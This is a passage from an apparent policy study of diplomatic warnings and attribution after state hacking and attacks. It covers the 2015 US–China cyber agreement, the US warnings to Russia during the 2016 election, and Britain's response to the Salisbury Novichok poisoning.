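Obama and Xi announced the agreement on 25 September. Its central promise is that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (The White House, *FACT SHEET*, 2015). The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, including the theft of the personnel records, or break-ins that prepare for sabotage, such as the later Volt Typhoon intrusions into American infrastructure.

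The word "knowingly" matters for private notices. A government that has never heard of a hacking group on its territory does not break the promise by failing to stop it. Once it receives a notice with names and dates, ignorance is a much weaker excuse. According to The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama accepted this. Obama asked that each government take such activity seriously once aware of it. He also said the two presidents had not discussed specific cases, which they left to their officials. Xi could therefore make a general promise without admitting to any particular theft.

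The rest of the agreement set out a procedure for handling complaints. Either government could ask the other for information about malicious activity, or for help to investigate it, collect electronic evidence or stop it at its origin. Both promised timely responses, within the limits of their own laws. Ministers were to meet by the end of 2015 and twice a year after that to review how quickly and how well each side had answered. The agreement described a new hotline for escalating problems that arose over a request, so the first report of an incident would go through an ordinary request.

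The ministers kept roughly to this schedule and held their third meeting in December 2016. At that time, Rice was still pressing the Chinese side on "the importance of fully adhering" to the promises, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned Price* (2016).

### How far the break-ins fell

FireEye published the best-known evidence on compliance in June 2016. It examined 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, using data going back to early 2013. It counted 262 network compromises, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 affected American organizations and 80 affected organizations in 25 other countries. The number of compromises began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Activity dropped again shortly before Xi's visit, and FireEye suggested that this drop might have been deliberate,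 to avoid embarrassment.

FireEye printed its monthly counts only as a graph, and press accounts of them differ. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. MIT Technology Review gives a peak of just over 70 a month in September 2013 and a level of 10 at the start of September 2015. The much-repeated figure of a 90% fall in two years comes from Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). It does not appear in FireEye's text, although FCW's numbers imply a slightly larger fall. If MIT Technology Review's numbers are right, intrusions had fallen by about six-sevenths from their peak before Obama and Xi announced the agreement.

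The counts make the last months look better than they were, because companies often discover break-ins long after they begin. The blog emptywheel pointed out that recent numbers might rise once victims called in FireEye to investigate hacks that had started months or years before. Investigators had had two years to find the intrusions of April 2014 but only weeks to find those of May 2016. FireEye also sees mainly its own customers' networks.

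Even so, hacking from China probably did fall. The director of the NSA testified in April 2016 that it had declined, and the head of the CIA agreed that summer. FireEye itself had little to gain from the news. In August it announced layoffs of about 10% of its staff, which its executives blamed on the drop in Chinese activity.

### Why they fell

John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division, credited the decline to the American combination of charges, sanctions and diplomacy. The timing gives him some support, because the decline started around the time of the indictment. Infosecurity Magazine's *China’s Military Has Reduced Cyber Espionage Attacks* reported that an unnamed official had told the Washington Post that the army's hacking decreased very significantly for a period afterwards.

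But Xi was reorganizing the army in the same months. He took charge of a new central body for internet security in February 2014, and the army set up a cyberspace intelligence centre in June. He was also prosecuting officers for corruption, and some of the hacking may have been a private business. This fits the prosecutors' claim that a state company had hired the unit to build the steel database. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, thought China was keeping the agreement because it wanted a modern army with less corruption. On this view, Xi gave up little by making the promise, because he was already stopping the practice for his own reasons. Daniel McWhorter, FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, said much the same.

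Another possibility is that the hackers became harder to detect. Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute said they had moved from "vacuum cleaner" collection, in which they took everything and sorted it later, to more precise thefts. Hackers who once took a solar company's price lists along with its designs might now take only the designs, so fewer thefts would appear commercial.

The hacking may also have moved to another agency. The Benton Institute's *Following US indictments, Chinese military scaled back hacks on American industry* says that officials and private analysts were reporting in late 2015 that the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, was still conducting significant commercial espionage. CyberScoop's *DOJ indictment spotlights China’s civilian intel agency* reports that Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, told an audience in 2018 that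 the ministry's hackers had always been technically better than the army's. Better hackers leave fewer traces, so a company like FireEye would detect fewer of their intrusions.

FireEye found no evidence that the groups it tracked had changed their behavior in a coordinated way, which is evidence against a single order from Beijing to stop. A decline concentrated in the army fits Xi's military reforms and American pressure equally well, because the 2014 charges named only army officers. FireEye credited the reforms, American pressure and public exposure of the hacking. The agreement came too late to have started the decline. The threat of sanctions is a more plausible cause of the final drop before Xi's visit and of the arrests.

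### Thefts after the agreement

The break-ins never stopped entirely. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Often it saw them install back doors or collect passwords but saw no data leave. In June 2016 a senior American official said the government was not ready to declare that China was complying fully.

In October 2017 the United States privately asked China to help stop Boyusec, a Chinese security firm. American prosecutors believed its staff had stolen data from the German engineering group Siemens and from Trimble, a maker of satellite navigation equipment, in 2015 and 2016. According to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Hacking* (2017), a Justice Department spokesman said officials received "no meaningful response" and so published the charges on 27 November. Boyusec had been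 removed from China's company register ten days earlier. China may have closed it quietly, or the owners may have heard about the American request and shut it themselves. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was not aware of the situation.

In November 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that China showed "no sign of ceasing" its theft from American companies' networks, according to MeriTalk. A month later the Justice Department charged two hackers from the group APT10. Prosecutors said the two had worked with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security and had compromised the clients of companies that manage other firms' computer systems in at least a dozen countries. Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that this violated China's 2015 commitment. Britain, which had obtained a similar promise in 2015,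 joined the accusation, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018).

These findings are often taken to mean that the theft resumed after a pause, which may be right for the army's hackers. But the U.S. Department of Justice dated the two men's campaigns from about 2006 to 2018, a period that includes the whole decline in FireEye's graph.

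## American warnings to Russia during the 2016 election

On 14 June 2016 the Washington Post reported that Russian hackers had broken into the network of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the Democratic Party's national organization. American officials took this for ordinary espionage, like China's theft of personnel records a year earlier. On 22 July WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, posted about 20,000 of the DNC's emails. Russia now appeared to be using what its spies had collected to influence an American election.

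Between late July and the end of December 2016, the United States privately warned Russia at least five times, publicly accused it of interfering in the election, and finally expelled some of its officials. The fullest account is the third volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, published in February 2020. The first warning came on 26 July, when Secretary of State John Kerry told Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, that election interference was serious and put relations at risk. The committee's main account of that conversation is redacted, including anything it recorded of Lavrov's answer.

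### What Brennan and Obama told the Russians

In early August a CIA courier brought the White House an envelope that only President Obama and three aides were allowed to read. The Press Democrat's *Obama's secret struggle to punish Russia for Vladimir Putin's election assault*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, describes the contents as a report "drawn from sourcing deep inside the Russian government". According to the report, Putin was directly involved in the operation and had given instructions to defeat or at least damage Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate, and help elect Donald Trump. Every later warning had to avoid revealing this source.

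On 4 August the CIA's director, John Brennan, spoke with Alexander Bortnikov, the head of Russia's security service, the FSB, on a call scheduled to discuss Syria and terrorism. Brennan later testified that he told Bortnikov that interfering in the election would destroy any near-term prospect of better relations. Bortnikov denied that Russia was doing so and accused Washington of meddling in Russian elections. When Brennan repeated the warning, Bortnikov denied it again but said he would inform Putin.

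Brennan revealed only that Washington blamed Russia, which newspapers had been reporting for weeks. He had good reason to say no more, since the FSB also hunts for foreign spies inside Russia. The CIA had delivered messages of this kind before. *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) describes how the agency occasionally sent John McLaughlin, then one of its leaders, to Moscow to let the Russians "know that you knew" while protecting its sources.

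Obama delivered the next warning himself on 5 September, at the end of a meeting with Putin at the G20 summit in Hangzhou, China. Only interpreters were with them. Obama said in December that he had told Putin to "cut it out" or face serious consequences, according to DW's *Obama warned Putin over US elections* (2016). He did not name the consequences. His national security adviser, Susan Rice, told the senators that this was deliberate, to suggest that he had a range of measures to choose from.

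Putin denied Russian involvement and complained that the United States had interfered in Russian elections and fomented "Orange" revolutions, a reference to the Ukrainian protests of 2004. According to a news report archived by News Sniffer, he also demanded proof. The United States could not safely grant this request, just as it could not safely accept North Korea's proposal of a joint investigation into the Sony attack.

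The warning at least left Putin free to stop without embarrassment. The public did not learn what Obama had said until after the election, and CyberScoop's *Deciphering President Obama’s cybersecurity talk with Vladimir Putin* treated the meeting as part of an effort to agree on basic norms for cyberspace.

### The public accusation of 7 October

Obama's advisers also wanted to tell the public, but they spent much of September deciding how. James Comey, the FBI's director, proposed a newspaper article on Russian interference. The others preferred a statement on behalf of all the intelligence agencies. Comey agreed with the statement's content, but by October he thought the election was too near for the FBI to sign it. On 7 October the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, and the secretary of homeland security, Jeh Johnson, issued it without him.

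They said that the agencies were "confident that the Russian Government directed" the recent theft of emails from American political organizations. Several states' election systems had also been scanned and probed, mostly from servers operated by a Russian company, but they said they were not yet able to attribute this activity to the Russian government.

Clapper and Johnson also blamed the Russian leadership without visibly relying on the CIA's source. *U.S. formally accuses Russian hackers of political cyber attacks* (Hosenball, Volz and Landay, 2016) quotes their reasoning that the "scope and sensitivity" of the operation meant only Russia's most senior officials could have authorized it. Anyone who followed the news could have reached the same conclusion, so Putin learned little about what the CIA knew. Clapper and Johnson left out the most explosive part of the intelligence, that Putin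 wanted Trump to win.

Shortly before they published the statement, Rice called the Russian ambassador, Sergey Kislyak, to her office and gave him a spoken warning and a letter from Obama to Putin. The letter was more specific than Obama had been in China, describing consequences that would hurt Russia's economy far more than anything it had yet experienced. About a week later Kislyak brought Putin's reply, which Rice called "denial and obfuscation". She found only one thing in it notable, a reminder that Russia was a nuclear power.

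Johnson expected the accusation to lead the news, but the public reaction was muted. The statement appeared at about 3:30 p.m. At 4:03 the Washington Post released the *Access Hollywood* recording, in which Trump boasted of groping women. About half an hour later, WikiLeaks began publishing emails taken from John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign.

### The cyber channel and the message of 31 October

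The Americans sent their last warning before the election through a channel that the two governments had created to clear up misunderstandings. Obama and Putin (2013) had announced three new links in *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin*. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had connected the two capitals since 1987, would carry formal inquiries about serious cyber incidents. A secure telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council during a crisis.

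The centers were useful because they were staffed around the clock, at the State Department in Washington and the Ministry of Defence in Moscow. According to the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*, each government could use them to put questions to the other's authorities quickly, which would reduce the risk of "misperception and escalation". The 2015 hotline between the United States and China had a narrower purpose.

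Such an inquiry makes most sense when the other government may not know about the attack, for instance because criminals carried it out. In 2016 the Americans believed that Russia's leaders had ordered the hacking. The GRU, the military intelligence service that ran much of the hacking, was also part of the ministry that staffed the Russian end of the link.

On 31 October, eight days before the vote, the United States used the centers for a cyber warning for the first time. *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016) explains that the message went by email, although many reporters called the link the "red phone". The message referred to the statement of 7 October and to the scanning of state election systems. In a passage quoted by NBC Philadelphia, the United States said that international law, "including the law for armed conflict", applied in cyberspace and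 that it would hold Russia to that law. The passage did not specify which acts would break the law or how the United States would respond, so it was milder than the network's summary, which described a threat to treat interference with the vote as an act of war.

Rice did not consider using the channel an escalation. Russian officials had often objected that Washington was not raising complaints through official channels, and the message removed that excuse. She thought Obama had already delivered the real warning in September. Another official said that the choice of channel was part of the message.

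The two governments exchanged eight messages, four each, but only three had any substance. The United States sent two of these, the original warning and further technical information about the hacking. The third was presumably Moscow's reply, in which it denied any connection with the activity and said it had also been a victim of some of it. emptywheel's *Now the Spooks Are Leaking Criticism of Obama's Sole Use* (2016) quotes an NBC report in which an official called the Russian response "non-committal". If Russia had really been a victim too, it could have helped by sending technical data of its own.

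Before the vote, US officials told NBC that they had sent Russia a back-channel warning, and the security specialist Robert M. Lee concluded that they wanted to reassure voters. More details leaked in December. emptywheel's *One Day After Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of Red Phone Call* (2016) argued that such leaks damage the trust that leaders of nuclear states need to speak frankly, and noted that Russia cut back its communications with the United States a day after the December leak. Relations were bad enough to explain the cutback without the leak. Still, leaks could also affect the AI incident channel of 2026, since a government may answer less openly if it expects its answer to appear in the press.

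### The expulsions of December

On 29 December the State Department ordered 35 Russian officials to leave the country within 72 hours and closed two Russian compounds, in Maryland and New York. Obama also imposed sanctions on nine Russian organizations and individuals, including the GRU, the FSB and four GRU officers. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI published declassified details of the tools and computer infrastructure that Russian intelligence had used. It was their first joint report of this type to blame a particular country.

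The package of expulsions and sanctions did not send a clear message about the election. The State Department presented the expulsions as a response to the harassment of American diplomats in Russia, and according to an article reprinted in The Press Democrat, officials had originally drawn up several of the measures to punish Russia for other things. People who had helped design the economic sanctions called their effect largely symbolic. Obama also approved a secret plan to plant cyber weapons in Russian infrastructure, but the plan could not deter Putin unless he learned of it, and it was still being prepared when Obama left office.

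Putin announced the next day that Russia would not expel any Americans in return and would wait to see what Trump did. The State Department had expected him to retaliate and worried because it had fewer diplomats in Russia than Russia had in the United States.

### How protecting the source slowed the response

Brennan kept the August report out of the president's daily intelligence briefing because he thought too many people read it. He briefed other officials in person. Their meetings followed the same security rules as the planning of the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. At first, the secretaries of State, Defense and the Treasury did not attend. Neither Michael Daniel, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, nor its senior director for Russia saw the intelligence until after the election.

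In late August Rice discovered that Daniel, who did not know about the small group, had been circulating possible responses to the hacking of the DNC. She thought far too many people had seen them. Daniel's team was told to concentrate on defence and pause its other work. The government therefore planned its response to a Russian hacking operation without the White House's specialists on Russia and hacking. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the secrecy was understandable but had "inadvertently constrained the administration's ability to respond".

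Secrecy also made it harder to win support in Congress. Brennan briefed eight congressional leaders one at a time between 11 August and 6 September, and nobody kept a formal record. When the administration then asked for a joint statement blaming Russia, some of them resisted. Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, recalled that Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, told officials to be careful they were not "getting used". At the end of September, congressional leaders sent state election officials a letter that warned of "malefactors" but did not mention Russia. Avril Haines, Rice's deputy, said the White House scaled back its options as a result.

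Besides the source, doubts about proof contributed to the delay. The agencies had been sure for months that Russian intelligence had directed the hacking, but they were less sure they could prove that Russia had also controlled the leaks. According to Reuters' *U.S. Obtained Evidence After Election That Russia Leaked Emails* (2017), until after the vote they lacked what they considered conclusive evidence that Russia had passed the DNC's material to WikiLeaks through a third party. Haines said that officials wanted a statement they would never have to take back.

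Officials revealed more about Putin's role after the election. On 15 December, the administration publicly suggested that Putin had personally authorized the hacking (Toh 2016). On 6 January 2017, the intelligence agencies published a declassified assessment that he had tried to help Trump win. Each disclosure gave the Kremlin's security officers a better idea of what the CIA had learned, and therefore who its sources might be.

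In September 2019 CNN reported that the United States had brought a highly placed source out of Russia in 2017. Other American outlets reported that the CIA had first offered to do so in late 2016. The source refused, citing family concerns, but accepted months later, after journalists had begun asking about the agency's informants. The Kremlin said that the man named in the Russian press as the source had not held a senior post. No public evidence suggests that Brennan's call or Obama's conversation with Putin put the source in danger. The declassified assessment and the press coverage are more likely causes. Either way, the CIA lost the source's reporting from inside the Kremlin.

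### Whether the warnings worked

Obama said in December 2016 that after his meeting with Putin "we did not see further tampering of the election process". IANS's *I told Putin to stop hacking of US election* (2016) reports his concession that the leaks through WikiLeaks "had already occurred". Rice likewise told the senators that officials had seen no sign of new hacking or forgery before the vote, and that the Podesta emails were already in Russian hands. She believed the warnings had some effect because Russia could have done more and decided not to, but she accepted that nobody could be completely sure. Haines believed that Obama's warning had helped stop Russia from manipulating the voting itself.

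Later evidence contradicts the claim that the hacking stopped. In October, GRU hackers looked for weaknesses in county websites in Georgia, Iowa and Florida. Days before the election, they sent Florida officials more than 100 emails that carried malicious software and appeared to come from an election equipment supplier. Russian operators kept posing as Americans on social media, and WikiLeaks published another batch of DNC emails on 6 November. The committee concluded that the warnings "may or may not have tempered Moscow's activity".

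No evidence has emerged that Russia changed any votes, but that does not show that it gave up a plan to do so, because the Americans never established whether Putin had one. Clapper and Johnson had said on 7 October that altering ballot counts would be extremely difficult, even for a state. That difficulty may have deterred Russia, or Russia may have wanted access to election systems only to learn about them or to spread doubt about the result. It may also have been satisfied with the leaks, which were already hurting Clinton and which no warning could undo.

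The warnings also differed in scope. Brennan and Obama had objected to interference in general, while the message of 31 October concentrated on state election systems. If Putin concluded that Washington cared most about the vote count, he could have kept the hackers away from it and continued the rest of the interference. The evidence fits that explanation, but it fits equally well with Russia having ignored the warnings.

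### The argument over restraint

During the campaign, officials disagreed about whether to hold back. Some argued that exposing the operation would make it less effective. Others feared that a warning would make Americans distrust the election, and Denis McDonough, Obama's chief of staff, spoke of "not doing the Russians' dirty work for them". At least one senior adviser urged Obama to be tougher with Putin, according to Today's *Obama used ‘red phone’ to warn Russia not to meddle*. Kerry did not fully understand why the government waited until late December, weeks after the election, to punish Russia. One former official later said "I feel like we sort of choked", according to Axios' *Obama knew Putin was interfering in the election*.

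Five Republican senators on the committee, including Marco Rubio and Tom Cotton, were the harshest critics. They argued that Obama had threatened Putin and then failed to act, teaching Putin that the threats were hollow. They were baffled that the administration had not prepared sanctions and expulsions in the summer to use as soon as Russia ignored a warning. Susan Collins, another Republican, blamed an "overly cautious approach" for interference that lasted well past the election, according to The Ripon Advance's *Burr, Collins announce latest report on Russia’s interference in U.S. elections*.

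Obama's defenders replied that by August it was too late to keep the stolen emails from WikiLeaks, and that the greater danger was still to come. According to The New York Times' *Obama Says He Told Putin* (2016), Obama held back because he feared provoking further hacking that could disrupt vote counting. He also thought Americans would see any retaliation as an attempt to help Clinton, for whom he was campaigning. The Treasury believed the remaining sanctions strong enough to hurt Russia would also hurt the United States or its European allies. After the election, officials could not promise that the next president would keep sanctions in place.

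These are good reasons for not punishing Russia before the vote, but they do not explain why officials were unable to tell whether it had obeyed their warnings. Rice said that the United States would have retaliated if it had detected new intrusions. New intrusions occurred, but senior officials did not know about them, and the Republican senators faulted the officials for not pressing the intelligence agencies to check. A conditional threat depends on the victim noticing when the suspect breaks the condition, so Russia had little reason to fear this one if it expected its hackers to go unnoticed.

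Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the committee, criticized the delay for a different reason. He thought an earlier, bipartisan warning might have led voters and journalists to treat the leaked emails as part of a Russian operation. Dylan and Maguire call this kind of benefit a "resilience gain", because disclosure helps the targets of an operation protect themselves even if the suspect state does not change its behaviour or answer. The statement of 7 October came an hour before the first of Podesta's emails appeared, too late to give much of this protection.

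## Britain's demand for an explanation after the Salisbury poisoning

In 2016 the United States warned Russia privately for more than two months before accusing it publicly. Britain did both on one afternoon in March 2018, eight days after a poisoning in Salisbury, a city in southern England.

On 4 March Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed on a bench in the city centre. A Russian court had convicted Skripal, a former GRU officer, of treason in 2006, and he moved to Britain four years later in a prisoner exchange. Scientists at Porton Down, a government defence laboratory a few miles away, identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. The Skripals survived, as did a police officer who fell ill after visiting their house.

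### Two explanations and a deadline

On 12 March the prime minister, Theresa May, told the House of Commons that Russia was "highly likely" to be responsible. She saw only two plausible explanations (*PM Commons statement on Salisbury incident*, 2018). Either the Russian state had attacked Britain directly, or the Russian government had lost control of its nerve agent and let others get hold of it.

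Boris Johnson, the foreign secretary, summoned the Russian ambassador that afternoon, asked him which it was, and gave Russia until the end of the next day to answer. Britain also demanded that Russia disclose its whole Novichok programme to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. According to the FCDO's *Update on UK response to the Salisbury Incident* (2018), Russia had to explain itself to the OPCW as well as to Britain.

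May told MPs that without a credible response from Russia, her government would conclude that Russia had used force unlawfully against the United Kingdom. She did not call the poisoning an "armed attack", the UN Charter's term for an act that entitles a state to use force in self-defence, and she did not yet say how she would punish Russia.

Britain set a short deadline because of how Russia had behaved after the murder of Alexander Litvinenko, a former FSB officer who died of radioactive poisoning in London in 2006. May reminded MPs that Russian promises to help with that investigation had ended in "denial and obfuscation". Jonathan Allen, a senior Foreign Office official, told a public inquiry in 2024 that Russia had "played all sorts of games" with the police, according to BBC News' *Official believes Putin ordered Novichok poisoning*. He said the government had been clear from the start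 that it would not let Russia drag things out again.

### Why the question gave little away

May gave four reasons for her conclusion: Porton Down had identified the agent, Russia had produced it before and could still do so, Russia had a record of state-sponsored assassinations, and the government believed that Russia saw some defectors as legitimate targets. The poisoners already knew which agent they had used, and the record of assassinations was public. Britain's knowledge of Russian production must have come partly from intelligence, but May attached no date, document or name to it. Russian security officers therefore had no specific record to look up, whereas the Libyans in 1986 had the dates of three cables.

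The form of the question also helped Britain. To accuse Moscow of ordering the attack, Britain would have needed evidence of an order, which usually comes from a source close to the person who gave it. May only had to claim that the poison was Russian and ask Russia to explain how it came to be used in Salisbury. Russian officials also had to answer without knowing whether British police had found the attackers, so later evidence might disprove whatever they said.

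Allen told the inquiry he thought Russia had never meant to keep the attack entirely secret. A nerve agent, unlike some other methods of killing, leaves investigators no doubt that a death was unnatural, and he believed Russia had chosen it as a warning. Kenneth Clarke, a Conservative MP, had argued in March 2018 that the Russian government wanted the attack to be recognized as its work. If they are right, Russia learned almost nothing from Britain's announcement that it had recognized the poison.

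Russia could not easily admit that it had lost a Novichok, however. In September 2017 it had announced that it had destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons, so admitting the loss would have meant admitting to a stock it had never declared. Russia therefore had as strong a reason to deny everything if it had lost the agent as if it had carried out the attack, and a denial could not show which of May's explanations was right.

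May's two explanations did not cover every possibility. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the Soviet programme and later emigrated to the United States, published the structures of several Novichoks in 2008, so a capable laboratory elsewhere could in principle have made one. May dismissed a third explanation as implausible because of Russia's motive and record, which were easier to dispute than a chemical analysis.

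Moscow might have been franker if Britain had asked only in private. Putin could have stopped without embarrassment after Obama's private warning in Hangzhou, but any answer to Johnson would have gone to Parliament. A victim state has more reason to ask privately if it thinks its rival really has lost control of something, such as an AI agent acting without any government's direction.

### Russia's request for a sample

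Russia's foreign ministry dismissed May's statement as "a circus show" and said Britain could not forgive Russia for winning the right to host that summer's football World Cup, according to DW. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, denied that Russia was involved and asked for a sample of the poison. He also complained that Britain was ignoring the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification.

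On 14 March, the leader of the opposition, Jeremy Corbyn, asked May in Parliament whether she had made a formal request under Article IX(2) of the convention, and how she had responded to Russia's request for a sample (House of Commons, *Salisbury Incident*, 2018). May replied that Johnson's meeting with the ambassador had given Russia its chance to disclose its programme. She did not mention Article IX or the sample.

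Russia's complaint had some basis. One paragraph of Article IX says that states should, whenever possible, first try to settle doubts about compliance by exchanging information and consulting each other. A state that receives a request must reply within ten days, with enough information to resolve the doubt. Britain had given Russia little more than one day. But the duty to explain would have fallen on Russia, as the state receiving the request. The paragraph does not entitle that state to examine the accuser's evidence before replying, or prevent the accuser from taking its concerns to the OPCW.

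Britain was reluctant to hand over a sample largely because of its experience after Litvinenko's death. A sample could also have helped the poisoners, since a Russian laboratory could have used it to work out how well the agent had survived and what the British had recovered, then published a rival result that nobody else could check.

Britain instead asked the OPCW to verify its analysis, so that outsiders could test the chemical evidence without Russia receiving any of it. In 2017, Davis and colleagues had proposed a similar approach for cyberattacks. In April Russia asked the OPCW's executive council to support a joint investigation, like the one North Korea had proposed after the Sony attack. The council rejected the proposal by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions.

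The argument continued after the OPCW became involved. Lavrov claimed that one of its laboratories had found a chemical not used in Russian nerve agents. Hughes (2025) concluded in the public inquiry's findings, *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess*, that this was a misunderstanding, because the OPCW had added the chemical as a tracer to the material it sent out.

### Winning over the allies

On 14 March, May told MPs in her *PM Commons Statement on Salisbury incident response* (2018) that Russia had offered no credible explanation and that the Russian state was culpable. She expelled 23 Russian diplomats the government had identified as undeclared intelligence officers. She also suspended high-level contacts and withdrew an invitation to Lavrov, but said that ending all dialogue with Russia was not in Britain's interest.

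The expulsions revealed more to Moscow than the accusation had. They showed which of its officers Britain had identified, and Moscow could guess that some of the others were still undetected. Britain also lost whatever it was learning by watching the 23 officers it expelled. May expected the expulsions to damage Russian spying in Britain for years and evidently thought this was worth the loss.

Theresa May had by then spoken to President Trump, Chancellor Merkel and President Macron. A French government spokesman said the same day that France wanted proof before deciding. British officials briefed the allies in private, and on 15 March the leaders of all four countries said in a joint statement that they saw no plausible alternative to Russian responsibility. The UK Government's *Amesbury nerve agent incident* reports that 28 allies later expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats.

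The briefings let Britain show its allies more than it showed Russia or the public. But Russia might have had a spy in any of the governments that received them, so officials probably had to remove the most sensitive details to protect sources. Because the briefings were secret, the public had to trust that the evidence that had persuaded Macron was good.

Allen told the inquiry that the 153 expulsions by various countries must have "really shocked" the Russian state and "severely dismantled" its spy network, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Putin would have authorised Novichok poisonings, senior officials says*. This is a British official's opinion of British policy, and no Russian evidence supports it. But the expulsions did Russia some harm, unlike the warnings of 2016.

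### What Britain declassified in April

On 3 April Gary Aitkenhead, Porton Down's chief executive, told Sky News that his scientists had not established where the agent was made and that the government had combined their findings with other sources. This was consistent with May's statement, which had presented the laboratory's work as one of four reasons for suspecting Russia. But Johnson had told German television in March that Porton Down was certain of the Russian connection, and Moscow exploited the discrepancy.

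The inquiry later identified another exaggeration by Johnson, who had written that Putin once threatened traitors with death. Hughes found that in 2010 Putin had spoken of traitors with contempt and predicted a bad end for them, but had not said that Russia would or should kill them. Russia's embassy was right to object to Johnson's claim, and the British case did not need it.

On 12 April the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not say who had made it. The next day Britain published Mark Sedwill's *Letter from the UK National Security Adviser to the NATO Secretary General*, which contained newly declassified intelligence connecting the poison to the Russian state.

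Sedwill revealed that GRU hackers had targeted Yulia Skripal's email accounts as far back as 2013. He wrote that Russia had tested ways of delivering chemical agents, "including by application to door handles". He said the highest concentration of the poison was on the Skripals' front door handle, according to SecurityWeek. He concluded that only Russia had the "technical means, operational experience and motive" for the attack, BuzzFeed reported.

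Disclosing the email hacking was fairly safe, since Britain could have learned of it from the accounts. The door-handle tests were riskier to disclose because few people can have known about them, and the FSB would have wanted to know which of them had talked. Sedwill gave no precise date or place for the tests, which made the source harder to find. He must have thought the risk worth taking because the tests matched a physical trace the police had found in Salisbury.

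The Russian embassy replied that Britain's case rested on speculation, "unverifiable intelligence" and the identification of the chemical, according to TASS's *May adviser’s letter contains no proof of Russia’s complicity in Skripal case*. Outsiders could verify the chemistry through the OPCW but could not verify the intelligence. In September they got evidence that did not depend on intelligence.

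### The suspects and their story

About 250 detectives had watched more than 11,000 hours of security camera footage and taken over 1,400 statements, according to the House of Commons' *Salisbury Update* (2018). On 5 September, the British authorities named two suspects, who had travelled as Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov. Sedwill told NATO's council the same day that there was enough evidence to charge them (NATO, 2018). Like the FBI's complaint against Park Jin Hyok, published a day later, the case relied largely on records that prosecutors could show in court.

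The two men then gave a television interview in Russia. They said they sold fitness supplements and had gone to Salisbury as tourists, and that snow had cut short their first visit and sleet had cut short their second. They also said they had never heard of Skripal and did not know whether they had been near his house.

The police had held back some of what they knew. Hughes describes four trips the men made on foot in Salisbury over the two days. Each time, they set off in the opposite direction from the city centre and came close to Skripal's street. Nobody had published this when the men gave their interview, so they could not adjust their story to fit it. Their visa applications also listed jobs that did not match the business they claimed to run together. Hughes thinks the men and their superiors may not have expected anyone to believe them.

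A victim state has reason to limit what it tells the suspect, both to protect its sources and because a suspect that does not know what the investigators have found may give an account that contradicts the evidence.

### The inquiry, and the poison left behind

The inquiry began as an inquest into the death of Dawn Sturgess, a 44-year-old woman from Salisbury. In June 2018 her partner, Charlie Rowley, gave her what looked like a bottle of perfume, and she sprayed it on her wrists. It contained Novichok, and she died on 8 July. An English coroner cannot use evidence that the government has withheld on security grounds, so the government converted the inquest into a public inquiry, which could hear secret evidence in closed sessions.

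The inquiry's chair, Anthony Hughes, a former Supreme Court judge, heard 40 witnesses in public in late 2024 and published his report in December 2025. Part of it remains secret, but he assured readers that nothing in the public part conflicted with the secret evidence he had accepted. The FBI could not offer a judge's assurance in 2014, when it asked the public to trust the agency making the accusation. Readers of the Hughes report still have to rely on a judge the British government appointed.

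Hughes found that Petrov and Boshirov, both linked to the GRU under other names, had attacked Skripal. According to GDN Online, he called the evidence of a Russian state attack "overwhelming" and concluded that Putin must have authorized the attack. The Independent quotes his finding that it was "expected to stand as a public demonstration of Russian power", which matches what Allen had told him.

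The Russian embassy had published several lists of "unanswered questions" about Salisbury since 2019. Hughes answered most of them, but he thought one or two were "patently designed" to make Britain reveal confidential intelligence and dealt with those in closed session. A suspect state can thus use demands for evidence to try to uncover intelligence sources, even years after an accusation.

Britain responded to the report by sanctioning the GRU, summoning the ambassador and naming eight officers over the malware aimed at Yulia Skripal, according to Taha (2025), in *Putin 'morally responsible' for Sturgess' death*. Sedwill had disclosed the malware in general terms in 2018, without naming the officers. The Russian ambassador, Andrei Kelin, said that British secret services had staged the poisonings, according to Black Country Radio's *Russia denies being behind Salisbury poisonings and warns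 of danger of war*.

Russia's denials made it harder to protect the public in Salisbury. Hughes concluded that the two men had left the bottle in a public or semi-public place before they flew home on 4 March, although he could not say how it reached Rowley almost four months later. He wrote that even a small quantity of the poison could kill many thousands of people. If Moscow had given any answer that mentioned surplus poison, even a false story about a theft, the police would have known to look for it. May's second explanation gave Russia a chance to offer such an answer, but her public deadline may have made Russia less willing to do so.

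### Notice before countermeasures

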